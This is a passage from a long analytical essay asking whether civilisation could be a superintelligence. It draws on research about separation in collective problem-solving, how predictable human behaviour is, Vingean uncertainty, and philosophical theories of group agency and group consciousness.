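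Unlike the walkers, who have reliable altimeters, scientists often have to judge an idea from a small and noisy study. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated this problem in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. The scientists in his simulation are like doctors choosing between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one. They use whichever looks better, see their neighbours' results and revise their opinions. Only the doctors who use the new treatment produce evidence about it, so if they all drop it, nobody will ever learn that it was better.

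Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 51%. Ten doctors each try the new one on 100 patients and drop it if the results they can see show fewer than 50% cured.

| | All ten share results | Five pairs share only within the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given doctor drops the new treatment | 25% | 36% |
| Chance that everybody drops it | 25% | 0.6% |

Each doctor is more likely to be right when everyone shares results, because each has more evidence, but when they are wrong, they are all wrong together. If doctors share results only in separate pairs, more of them make the mistake, but at least one pair almost always keeps testing and can convince the others later. In Zollman's simulations, communities whose members saw fewer of one another's results were more reliable but took longer to agree.

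This effect is a poor reason for scientists to hide their results, because it depends on the problem being hard. Ten doctors who shared everything would hardly ever drop the new treatment if it cured 60% of patients, or if it cured 51% and each of them had tried it on 10,000 patients. Separation makes up for studies that are too small, so a larger study is better where one is possible.

Zollman's review of the field, Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, reaches a similar conclusion about difficulty. Models and experiments consistently find that variety helps with hard problems, but people can usually solve easy ones on their own. Limiting contact is only one way to keep variety, and stubborn people can have the same effect. Both slow down agreement, and both can leave a community permanently divided. People also tend to explore too little when left to themselves, because the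 explorer pays for the failures and everybody shares the successes. (The prize in Kitcher's example is one way of paying explorers.)

### Three pairs and a virtual virus

*Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016) reports the best-known experiment on partial separation. Derex and Boyd recruited 144 students in Montpellier, put them in groups of six and asked them to invent a medicine for a virtual virus. Each player started with six ingredients and had 72 attempts to mix three of them. Every mixture got a score, and higher scores earned players more money.

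Some mixtures also produced a new ingredient. One mixture gave ingredient A1, which made better mixtures possible and could lead to A2 and then A3. Another gave B1, which could lead to B2 and then B3. A player who had progressed on one path had little reason to try the other, because starting again meant lower scores. But nobody could get beyond the third level without combining A3 and B3.

In 12 of the groups, all six players saw one another's results after every attempt. In the other 12, the players worked in three pairs and saw only their partner's results for the first 36 attempts. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three attempts and then returned to their own pair, until everyone had visited once.

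| | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| Found A3 | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Found B3 | 4 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Found both | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Combined them to reach the fourth level | 0 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

If the two arrangements worked equally well, all seven successes would fall among the partly connected groups by chance only about once in 440 times. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, as in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, but on average their medicines stopped improving after only 35 attempts. When somebody found a useful new ingredient, the players who could see it usually adopted it within two attempts, so everybody was soon building on the same discoveries.

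In three of the five partly connected groups that failed, all three pairs took the same path, so they had nothing to combine. If each pair picks one of two paths at random, this should happen a quarter of the time, or in three groups out of 12. With ten separate pairs it would happen only about once in 500 times, so a civilisation with many separate groups is much less likely to fail this way.

In the other two groups, the pairs had started on different paths, but the visits, which let seven groups combine two lines of work, came too soon. The pair that was behind saw the other pair's higher scores, switched to its path and abandoned their own.

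### How much separation is best

Derex and Boyd warn that the game made learning unrealistically easy, because a visitor could copy a recipe and use it at once, and nobody forgot anything. Outside the laboratory, a small isolated group may lose skills, as Henrich thought the Tasmanians had. In line with this, *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) used a model to show that a population accumulates the most culture when it is neither united nor very fragmented.

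An earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts had the opposite result. Their players searched a map with many peaks, and well-connected groups did better. Derex and Boyd explain that those players could jump to any point on the map at any time, so a group could leave a low peak. In the medicine game, each discovery opened up places that players couldn't have reached before. Derex and Boyd argue that technology is more like the medicine game, since nobody could have tried a jet engine before people had learned to make suitable metals.

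There is also no single amount of connection that is best for every outcome, even in simulations. In *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the highest level of development that a population reached, but reduced the number of different innovations. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links. In *Technological progress and innovation cascades in Watts-Strogatz networks* (2026), replacing local links with random long-distance ones slowed progress where people had few links and sped it up where they had many.

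Whether separate groups help also depends on the kind of problem. Two switches often control the light on a staircase, and the light is on when exactly one of them is up. Somebody who can see only one switch can't tell whether the light is on. In *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (2026), simulated voters faced problems of this type as well as simpler ones in which each clue counts separately. One large group did best on the simpler problems. On the staircase type, the best results came from an intermediate number of groups whose verdicts were then combined. With too few groups, there weren't enough different verdicts to combine, and with too many, each group was too small to contain different opinions.

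Separate groups also need something in common, as the literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's disease had in the viscosity of blood. Suppose two people each know n things and s of these are the same. A chain from something only the first person knows, through something both know, to something only the second knows can then take

s × (n − s)²

forms. If each knows 30 things, there are no such chains when they share nothing or everything, about 2,200 when they share three, 4,000 when they share ten and 2,000 when they share 20. The best overlap here is a third.

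Kim and Abe (2026), in *Overlap and topology shape synergy in collective knowledge integration*, did this more realistically, with networks in which only some ideas connect. They counted how often combining two people's knowledge created a shorter route between two ideas than either person had alone. This happened most often when their knowledge overlapped to an intermediate degree, in all four types of network they tried. The result favours Campbell's fish scales over both sealed departments and a world in which everybody reads the same things.

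They also found that more opportunities can lead to fewer discoveries. A moderate number of long-distance links created more unknown ideas that connected to both people's knowledge, but even more that didn't, so the simulated explorers found the useful ones less often. A mathematician who reads ten new journals may also find useful ideas less often, for the same reason.

What people tell each other may matter more than how many people they talk to. Colas, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation*, simulated ten players who started with water, fire, earth and air and combined them to make up to 720 things, such as steam from water and fire. A language model wrote and improved programs that set who told whom about which attempts. The best program led to 37% more discoveries than the best of the standard arrangements, which included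 pairs with occasional visits.

Colas and colleagues then took a hundred of the most successful programs and kept who talked to whom, and when, but picked the messages at random. The average number of discoveries fell from 88 to 67, about what the players managed with no contact at all. So in this game, partial separation helped only when players heard things they could use, such as a recipe for which they already had one ingredient, or news that a combination they were about to try had failed. Still, two of the five best programs had players share mostly within small groups at first and between groups later.

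These programs have access to everything that every player knows, which no journal editor has, and nobody has yet tried them on human groups. Still, their results suggest that the argument from specialisation should focus more on missing messages than on missing links.

### From games to disciplines

Real fields are much harder to study than groups of students. One of the few long records comes from Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* found that, after the Second World War, players used the greatest variety of openings when they belonged to many small communities, and that variety fell as they joined fewer, larger ones. But more variety doesn't necessarily mean better play. Players may have dropped some openings because they were bad, especially once they could learn better ones from programs.

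Players in the medicine game learned within seconds how good a mixture was, and everyone agreed on the score, whereas economists and sociologists may disagree for decades about which of two theories is better. The games therefore probably exaggerate the danger of contact between groups, since a sociologist who hears about a successful economic model doesn't usually switch to economics soon afterwards.

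Scientists can also get stuck for other reasons. In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners’ exploration* (2025), Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues gave people somebody else's theory and found that they explored fewer alternatives, whether or not the theory was right. A textbook could have this effect on a whole field even if nobody compared scores.

The ingredients in the medicine game also had no meaning, so players could only guess which ones went together, whereas a chemist can rule out most combinations in advance. *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution* (2025) combined simulations with an experiment on 1,243 people and found that such knowledge directs people towards plausible combinations and greatly helps a group to build on its discoveries. This knowledge makes combining two fields easier, but only for somebody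 who understands both.

Visits also took little time in the game. Three attempts out of 72 are about 4% of the session, and the same share of a 40-year career would be 20 months. A geometer might learn some useful number theory in that time, but few would spend it that way without knowing in advance that it would be worthwhile.

Perhaps the greatest difference is that Derex and Boyd designed the game so that A3 and B3 would fit together. The game shows what partial separation can do when two lines of work can be usefully combined, but not how often they can be.

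Even so, the experiment fairly tests the assumption behind the argument from specialisation, that more contact is always better, and the assumption fails. Some of the division between fields probably helps civilisation by keeping unpopular lines of work alive. Division does harm when nobody ever combines the separate results. If the pairs in Montpellier had never met, one pair could have held A3 and another B3 until the end of the game without anybody reaching the fourth level. The literatures on fish oil and Raynaud's disease were in this position until Swanson read both.

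Specialisation can give people a reason to seek out other groups. *Cultural evolution, social ratcheting and the evolution of human division of labour* describes simulations of 15 groups that start with no contact and may form links. When people could remember only a limited number of tools and learned from each other, they formed at least five times as many links between groups as in the other scenarios. People with unlimited memory had little need of outsiders and formed very few links. But the simulated people were more likely to look for a partner in another group when that group had a more varied set of tools than their own, so in effect they could see what it had to offer, which researchers in real fields often can't do.

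## Whether people act predictably, and what that would show

Even if researchers could see what every other field had to offer, someone would still have to act on that knowledge. The argument from specialisation adds that humans carry out every plan and act predictably. This claim could mean either of two things.

Saying that people act predictably could mean that their behaviour is *foreseeable*, so an opponent could work out what civilisation was about to do and prepare for it. A striker's skill is much less use if the goalkeeper knows which way the ball will go. Similarly, a civilisation whose every move was foreseeable would be easy to beat, however much it knew.

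Or it could mean that people's behaviour is *routine*. Most people work in jobs that existed before they took them, and do them roughly as their predecessors did. If everything civilisation does is made up of routine steps, perhaps it never does anything that its members wouldn't recognise. It could then be very productive without being a quality superintelligence.

Behaviour can be routine without being predictable. A share trader follows the same few steps every day, but knowing those steps isn't enough to predict what she will buy on Thursday.

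### Where people go

The best-known evidence that people are predictable comes from mobile phone records. In *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, Song and three co-authors (2010) studied three months of these records for 50,000 people. Whenever someone used their phone, the phone company recorded the nearest mast, which placed the person within an area of about three square kilometres. The researchers dropped 5,000 people whose records had too many gaps, then estimated how well the best possible method could predict where each of the others would be in the next hour.

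They measured uncertainty in bits. If somebody chose among 64 places at random every hour, the uncertainty would be six bits, or six yes-or-no questions. The typical person's uncertainty was only 0.8 bits, about the same as a random choice between 1.7 places. A standard result in information theory turns this into the highest possible success rate, Π:

S = −Π log₂ Π − (1 − Π) log₂(1 − Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

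Here S is the uncertainty and N is the number of places the person visits. With S = 0.8 and N = 64, Π is about 93%. Most people were close to that figure, however far they travelled, and nobody was below 80%.

Northeastern University's *Human behavior is 93 percent predictable, research shows* (2010) claims much more in its headline than the study found. The 93% figure covers only location, and it is a ceiling on the accuracy any method could achieve. Simply guessing that people will be wherever they usually are at that hour of the week would have been right about 70% of the time. Predicting where people are also doesn't reveal what they are thinking. If Einstein had carried a phone in 1905, the phone company could have predicted very well that he would be at the patent office in Bern on weekday mornings without learning anything about relativity.

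Much of the predictability comes from people staying where they are. In *An alternative approach to the limits of predictability in human mobility*, Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2016) used location data from the phones of 604 people, mostly students at the Technical University of Denmark. At about the same scale as Song's study, predicting that nobody would move was right 88% of the time. Ikanovic and Mollgaard then ignored how long people stayed in each place and asked only where they would go next.

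| What the method predicts | Ceiling | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Location in the next hour (Song) | 93% | 70% |
| Location in the next hour (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 96% | 88% |
| Next place visited (Ikanovic and Mollgaard) | 71% | 40% |

Prediction methods can sometimes get close to the limit of predictability. Lu, Wetter and colleagues, in *Approaching the limit of predictability in human mobility*, analysed the movements of 500,000 people in Côte d'Ivoire and put the limit at 88%. Simple models based on where each person had just been were right at least 87% of the time.

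Much of the remaining error in predicting where people go comes from new places. *Understanding predictability and exploration in human mobility*, which followed more than 400 people, found that predictions were less accurate when people went somewhere for the first time or visited a place only once. Past behaviour is a poor guide to what somebody does for the first time, and the moves an opponent would most want to foresee, such as a new weapon, are all of this kind.

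### How lives turn out

People are much harder to predict over years than over hours. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, invited researchers to predict six outcomes for American families when a child was 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The researchers had 12,942 pieces of information about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They were given the outcomes for half the families and had to predict the rest.

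In all, 160 teams took part. Salganik and colleagues scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from guessing the average for everyone)

so a perfect team would score 1, and a team that did no better than guessing the average would score 0. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Even a score of 0.2 means that the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would have been with the same guess for every child. A simple formula that used just four pieces of information did nearly as well as the best teams and better than many of the others.

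The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than the best prediction was to the truth. Averaging the predictions hardly helped because they had similar errors.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the teams had missed. The most accurate method had predicted that a boy they call Charles would have a grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4, but his was 1.75. He went to school online and had worked that term in the basement, where he often played video games. His grades recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs. The father of a girl they call Bella died after the last survey the teams could use, and her schoolwork collapsed.

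Asking families more questions wouldn't necessarily help. The answers would leave out less about each family, but each set of answers would also be rarer, so there would be fewer similar families to learn from. Just 37 yes-or-no questions allow about 137 billion possible sets of answers, more than the number of people who have ever lived.

An opponent who kept watching would have seen Charles go down to the basement, and Lundberg and colleagues think predictions over a day or so may be much more accurate. Such short warnings are more useful to an opponent who thinks faster. With an hour's warning, a mind running ten thousand times faster than a brain would have more than a year of its own time to prepare.

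### How societies change

A society could be easier to predict than its members, because individual surprises may cancel out. Suppose each of a million houses independently has a 1% chance of catching fire this year. Nobody can predict which houses will burn, but the number that do will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300.

Social trends are harder to predict. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two forecasting tournaments. In the first, 86 teams of social scientists forecast up to 12 measures of American society, such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. On average they did no better than 802 members of the public or three simple statistical rules, such as continuing a straight line. They beat all three rules on only one measure.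 In the second tournament, six months later and with newer data, 120 teams beat all three rules on five measures but did worse than a straight line on polarisation.

The pandemic made this year unusually hard to forecast. Forecasters who do no better than a simple rule can also still be nearly right, since "next month will be like this month" is an excellent forecast when little changes. So the tournaments are stronger evidence that experts added little than that what happened was unforeseeable.

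New technology may be harder to foresee. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* checked 40 breakthroughs that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* had predicted, and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales. Sales are a crude measure, since a cheap vaccine can matter more than an expensive phone. The paper adds that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener did better, with more than 40% of their 1967 technology forecasts coming true. American government agencies have tried since the 1960s to predict surprising growth in research, but according to *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research*, nobody had found a generally accepted method that worked on a large scale.

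### Choices in the laboratory

Language models have made some kinds of choice easier to predict. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) further trained a version of Meta's model Llama on about ten million responses by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In one common type of experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between slot machines and sees what each one pays. The resulting model, also called Centaur, gets a description of the experiment and the person's choices so far, and predicts the next choice. In nearly every experiment, it predicted the choices of people who weren't in its training data better than psychologists' specialised models did.

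Critics deny that this makes Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people choose. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't could get the same score if only their outputs count. These are reasonable objections to Centaur as psychology, but they would matter little to an opponent, who only needs to know what people will do, not why.

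A more important limitation here is that the experimenter usually chooses the options. Nobody could have given the mathematicians working on Erdős's unit distance problem a list of options that included the right construction, because thinking of it was the hard part.

An opponent could still gain a lot by exploiting habits that many people share. The crowd that played Levy Rozman at chess had a "capturing fever", and anyone who knew about it could have offered the crowd pieces that were bad to take.

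### Predictable people and surprising results

Even if people were perfectly predictable, civilisation might not be. A chess program runs on a processor that does only simple operations, such as adding or comparing two numbers, and an engineer can say exactly what each operation will do. Someone who plays chess badly still can't predict the program's moves.

A reader's comment under Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objects that one could predict every move a chess program makes by working through its calculations on paper. That's true, but it would take far too long. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. A person examining one position a second would need more than a thousand years to get through what Deep Blue examined in three minutes. An opponent has to predict a move before the program plays it, so knowing how each part of the program behaves isn't enough.

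Some systems with very simple rules are unpredictable in practice. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each bounce multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has grown to the size of a disk. The pinball isn't intelligent, so being hard to predict isn't evidence of intelligence.

Civilisation needs people to be fairly predictable, because its long procedures would hardly ever work if people did their steps only when they felt like it. A hospital sterilises its instruments the same way every day because that way works, and acting less predictably would not make the hospital more intelligent.

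The claim about routine has the same weakness as the claim about foresight. In principle, eight billion people doing arithmetic could very slowly simulate Einstein's brain, and each would understand their own sums without recognising general relativity in them. In the more realistic example of the tin market, the toymaker knows that he has switched to zinc, but nobody can see the whole chain of adjustments that his switch is part of.

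For most of civilisation's achievements, though, somebody understands the main idea. No one person knows how to make every part of an airliner, but plenty of engineers can explain why it flies. So civilisation rarely does anything that would baffle all its members. That is some evidence that it isn't a quality superintelligence, but the evidence comes from what people can understand, not from how predictably they act.

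### Knowing who will win but not how

Unpredictable behaviour is a sign of intelligence only if it also succeeds. Yudkowsky calls this combination *Vingean uncertainty*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a human with artificially increased intelligence, and an editor replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

If you could predict every move that Deep Blue would make, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player can't predict them all, but can still be confident that Deep Blue will win. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains what is unusual about this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue:

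1. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. If there are 20 and you have no idea, you can give each of them 5%.
2. RandomBlue picks its moves at random, using the probabilities that you would write down for Deep Blue in the same position.
3. In any given position, you therefore have the same expectations about both players' next move.
4. You still expect to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

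The difference is clearest when one of them makes a move you thought very unlikely. If Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something and are in more trouble than you thought, but the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

There are exceptions. Two people who know the basic strategy at noughts and crosses will always draw, and no superintelligence could do better against them on the board. A system can also be surprising without being clever. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) suggests that an AI less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching through options they find hard to think about.

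Civilisation often looks like Deep Blue to an individual. You can be confident that the shops will have bread next week without knowing which farmers, millers and drivers will get it there. If a road closes and the bread arrives by a route you'd never have thought of, you probably assume somebody had a good reason. But when a government or a central bank does something surprising, most people don't conclude that it understands the situation better than they do, and sometimes it plainly doesn't. This is close to Arbital's view that corporations are better at building things than at strategy.

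The impression would be much stronger for somebody from 1517. In his MIRI reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky writes that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from their point of view, and he gives the example of an air conditioner. It compresses a gas, which makes it hot, lets the heat escape outdoors, and then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the house. Somebody from 1517 who saw the design wouldn't recognise it as a way of cooling a house, because they wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky denies that corporations are superintelligences, but his example is one of the better arguments that present civilisation would look like one to people in the past.

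But the visitor from 1517 mainly lacks information. A bright one could learn enough about gases in an afternoon to understand the drawing, which a chimpanzee could never do. A quality superintelligence would have to be as far above us as we are above chimpanzees, and the air conditioner isn't evidence of a gap that large.

A rival civilisation of equal size would have its own engineers and could show them the drawing. *more on predicting agents* suggests that one way to compare the intelligence of two agents is by how well one can predict the other. In its example, an agent acts according to a polynomial, and the predictor can handle polynomials only up to a certain complexity. A predictor that knows only straight lines can't predict an agent that follows a parabola, but one that also knows parabolas can work out the whole curve from three exact observations. Two equal civilisations would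 know roughly the same curves, so each could predict many of the other's ordinary moves.

Two equal rivals could also keep their important moves secret, or choose between them at random. If a striker tosses a coin to decide which side to aim a penalty, even a goalkeeper who is a brilliant psychologist will guess wrong half the time. So they would often surprise each other, but neither rival would have any particular reason to expect to lose, unlike a weak chess player facing Deep Blue.

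Arbital adds that we can sometimes recognise intelligence without knowing its goal. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that its designers were very clever without knowing what the electricity was for. An alien visitor who found our power lines could draw a similar conclusion about our engineers. But to be confident that civilisation would win, the visitor would have to know what it was trying to do, as we know that Deep Blue is trying to checkmate its opponent.

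## Whether civilisation is a single agent

Civilisation's members have aims, and so do many of its organisations, but it isn't obvious that civilisation as a whole has any. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence, partly because they "are not intellects", but he didn't argue for that claim. Philosophers have since worked out fairly exact conditions for a group to be an agent, meaning that it forms its own beliefs and aims and acts on them with some consistency.

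The usual reason to doubt that civilisation is a single agent is that we seem to be speaking loosely when we say a group believes or wants something. Pettit (2003) quotes the philosopher Anthony Quinton in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. Quinton held that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law, we only mean that all or most workers are. If he is right, a group's beliefs are just a summary of its members' beliefs, and the group has no separate mind.

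### Three judges and two questions

Pettit's answer starts with a court of three judges. They must find a defendant liable if and only if he caused an injury and had a duty of care towards the victim.

| | Did he cause the injury? | Did he have a duty of care? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | No |
| Judge B | No | Yes | No |
| Judge C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

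The majority's findings are inconsistent even though each judge's are consistent. The majority finds that the defendant caused the injury and had a duty of care, yet finds him not liable, because A and C form the majority on the first question, B and C on the second, and only C is in both majorities.

This contradiction can become more likely as groups grow. Suppose each judge independently says yes to each of the first two questions 60% of the time. A court of three will contradict itself in this way about 12% of the time, and a court of 101 about 96%. In the larger court, a majority nearly always says yes to each question, but only about 36 judges say yes to both.

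If the judges vote only on liability, the defendant goes free. If they vote on the first two questions and let the law settle the third, he is liable. Pettit calls this choice the *discursive dilemma*. A group can follow the majority on every question or make sure that its answers fit together, but it can't be certain of doing both. (Requiring unanimity would prevent contradictions, but the group would often decide nothing.)

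In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own a company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should buy it only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker rejects a different one of these points and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the purchase. But two out of three accept each point. If the company decides by voting on each point separately, it will buy something that none of its members thinks it should buy. Its judgement then can't be a summary of theirs, which is what Quinton's account requires it to be.

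A group can also run into the dilemma over several months. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September on whether to spend more on everything else. Even if every member has a consistent plan, the party may end up promising to spend more on everything without raising taxes. Voters would laugh at that promise, so a party that wants to achieve anything has to let its earlier decisions limit its later ones.

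### What a group agent needs

In 2011 Pettit and the philosopher Christian List developed this argument into a general theory. They require three things of any agent, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Group Agency*, a review of their book:

- It has states that represent how things are.
- It has states that represent how it wants things to be.
- It can act to change things when the two don't match.

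As List (2021) points out in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, somebody who thinks there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. A thermostat also meets them, but only barely, although we can explain a thermostat perfectly well without mentioning beliefs.

For a group, the hard part is having beliefs that fit together. List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining members' opinions on connected questions can have all of these properties:

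- It works whatever consistent opinions the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of opinions.
- It counts every member equally.
- It settles every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question.

A procedure can have any three of them. A dictatorship is consistent but gives up equal counting, so the group's opinions are simply the dictator's. List and Pettit prefer to give up the last property, as the court does when it votes on the first two questions and derives the third. The members' opinions together still determine the group's, so the theory doesn't need any mysterious group spirit.

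The reviewer objects that a group is less independent than it seems because its members choose its procedure. This is true of a new club, but most judges and civil servants inherit their procedures, and people don't choose how their own brains weigh evidence either.

A group also needs a way to act on its opinions. According to *Five elements of group agency* (2023), it must be able to pursue its goals flexibly, and its members must accept guidance from an authorised spokesperson or a "constructed voice". The group can then make and keep commitments. A court's procedure for reaching a verdict might count as a constructed voice.

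### Firms, states, science and humanity

A firm qualifies as an agent fairly easily. Its board sets aims, its accounts record how it is doing, and its managers can sign contracts that bind it. List suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit economists' model of a rational agent better than any human does.

Firms can still be very bad at knowing things. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left port with its bow doors open and sank, killing almost 200 people. The captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge, and the company had no reliable procedure for telling him whether they were closed. An inquiry blamed sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts found no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. List thinks holding the company itself responsible would have helped fill this gap in responsibility.

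A firm is also a narrow agent. Pettit accepts that a group's judgements usually cover only what its purposes require, so a cannery has a view on the price of tin but probably none on the quality of a sonnet. If an intellect is something with beliefs and aims, Bostrom was wrong to say that companies aren't intellects, but he could still deny that they are superintelligences because they do badly in too many fields.

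States have much wider interests. They fight wars, run schools and sign treaties. List notes that scholars of international relations often model them as rational players, as with the United States and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. He doesn't think disagreement among citizens counts against treating a state as an agent, provided that doing so is still needed to explain what the state does.

States are probably agents, but they are less consistent than firms. Much like Pettit's political party, the US Congress can contradict itself, because it votes separately on spending, taxes and the limit on government borrowing. It can order more spending than the other two votes allow. Congress has usually corrected this, often at the last minute, by raising or suspending the limit before the government ran out of money. Elections can also reverse a state's aims every few years.

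The scientific community doesn't meet List and Pettit's conditions for being an agent, though a laboratory or a national academy can. The community has something like beliefs, since there is a scientific opinion on most scientific questions, and Polanyi pointed out that no single mind holds it. But nobody has the authority to say what that opinion is, and no procedure forces different fields to remove the contradictions between them. The community also has no aim that its members must serve and no way of acting as a whole.

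Science may benefit from not needing a single official answer to each question. Pettit says that group agents record their beliefs as yes or no, without the degrees of confidence that people have. If chemists in the 1770s had had to agree on one answer, they would probably have chosen phlogiston, and the few working on the rival theory might have found it harder to carry on.

Of the four, humanity has the weakest case for being a single agent. Nobody can sign a contract for it or make it keep one. It can appear to have an aim, as when nearly every state agreed in 2015 to try to keep global warming well below 2°C, but each state chose its own emissions cuts, and the promised cuts didn't add up to enough.

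States did much better with the gases that damage the ozone layer, which they agreed in 1987 to phase out. But even this success doesn't make humanity an agent. List says that when villagers cooperate to provide something they all need, the village doesn't become an agent in addition to the villagers. The ozone treaty seems to be the same kind of cooperation, with states in place of villagers.

### Do group minds explain anything?

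The philosopher Robert Rupert doubts that even firms have minds. In *Against Group Cognitive States*, he grants that people easily understand a sentence like "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system", but asks whether it is literally true. His main argument, as *Group Cognition & Explanatory Simplicity* (2012) summarises it, is that we can always explain a group's intelligent behaviour by the minds of its members alone, and that this explanation is simpler because it doesn't add a group mind.

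List, by contrast, argues that we should provisionally accept that firms and states are agents, because social scientists can't explain their behaviour without treating them as agents. Physicists believe in gravity on similar grounds, since they can't explain falling objects without it.

The company that bought protection against electrocution gives some support to both Rupert and List. We can fully explain the purchase by describing how each worker voted and how they turned the votes into a decision, without mentioning a company belief. Rupert's explanation is simpler in the sense that it contains fewer kinds of thing. But a similar description of a firm with 100,000 employees would be far too long to use. List's explanation requires fewer facts, since "it wants to enter the Japanese market" might explain most of what the firm does next year.

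If we should always prefer the explanation that posits fewer kinds of thing, we would also have reason to doubt that individual people have beliefs, since neurons might explain everything people do. Rupert could reply that we can explain what a committee does by what its members do, whereas nobody can explain why someone went to make tea in terms of neurons. That difference is real, but it may only reflect how little we know about neurons.

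Some defenders of group minds concede that a firm's beliefs are a different kind of state from a person's, but say that both are mental in a broader sense. In *Group Minds and Natural Kinds* (2019), Rupert doubts that the two have enough in common to count as mental even in that sense. He has not ruled out group minds, however. In his earlier *Minding one's cognitive systems* (2005), he calls the obstacles genuine but allows that later research might overcome them.

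Another objection to the case for calling society a superintelligence comes from Ludwig's *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, which argues that when a group solves a problem, it follows only that several agents solved it together. There need not be a further agent, even if no member could have solved it alone. Ten people can lift a car off somebody without there being an eleventh agent that lifts it. By the same reasoning, the fact that society runs hospitals nobody could run alone doesn't show that society is an agent.

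### Intelligence and consciousness

A group could think without feeling anything. In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) separates awareness, which means having information and being able to use it, from experience, such as the taste of tea or the pain of a headache. He sees no problem with awareness in groups. He says his university even sleeps, in a sense, because its offices close for the vacation and it responds only to emergencies such as a scandal. It is much harder to say whether a group has experiences.

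The American philosopher Ned Block devised the best-known case against it in 1978. In *The China Brain*, an extract from his work, little men inside a head each follow one simple rule, such as pressing a button when a card shows the letter G and a particular light is on. Together they process signals just as your brain does. Block then replaces them with a billion people in China, who communicate by radio and control an artificial body.

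Block thought it very doubtful that this system would feel anything. If it doesn't, then functionalism, the theory that experience is just a matter of the roles a brain's states play, is false. But someone who agrees with Block can still accept that the system solves problems, because the body would eventually give the same answers as you. The case also shows little about actual societies, because the real population of China isn't organised like a brain.

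Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues in the opposite direction:

1. According to materialism, people are conscious because of how their matter is organised.
2. Materialists should accept that rabbits are conscious, since their brains are much like ours.
3. They should also accept that strange aliens would be conscious if they talked and behaved as we do, even if their brains were spread among detached limbs or made up of ten million insects.
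4. So a conscious being can have scattered parts, and the parts can be animals.
5. The United States processes information, pursues goals and monitors itself at least as well as a rabbit does.
6. So the United States is probably conscious.

For step 5, Schwitzgebel estimates that if one American in 300 is watching internet video at a million bits a second, people are already sending each other 10¹² bits a second. But if Zheng and Meister are right that a viewer takes in only about ten bits a second, viewers take in about a hundred-thousandth of what they are sent. Schwitzgebel accepts that attention filters out most of what people see, but replies that something similar happens to signals between neurons.

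David Chalmers suggested, but did not endorse, a way to resist the argument. If two clever people operated a mammoth from inside its hump by talking to each other, nearly all its cleverness would come from them rather than from how they were connected. We might therefore deny that the mammoth itself was conscious. The United States may be more like this mammoth than like a brain, whose neurons aren't clever at all.

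List tentatively denies group consciousness for another reason. He relies on the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how tightly a physical system combines information. On this theory, when one such system contains another, only the one that integrates the most is conscious. Schwitzgebel objects that a large and complicated enough election could then make every voter unconscious, and that a single postal vote might be enough to cause this. *What it might be like to be a group agent* accepts the link with integration but calls List's conclusion too quick, since groups could in principle integrate information well enough.

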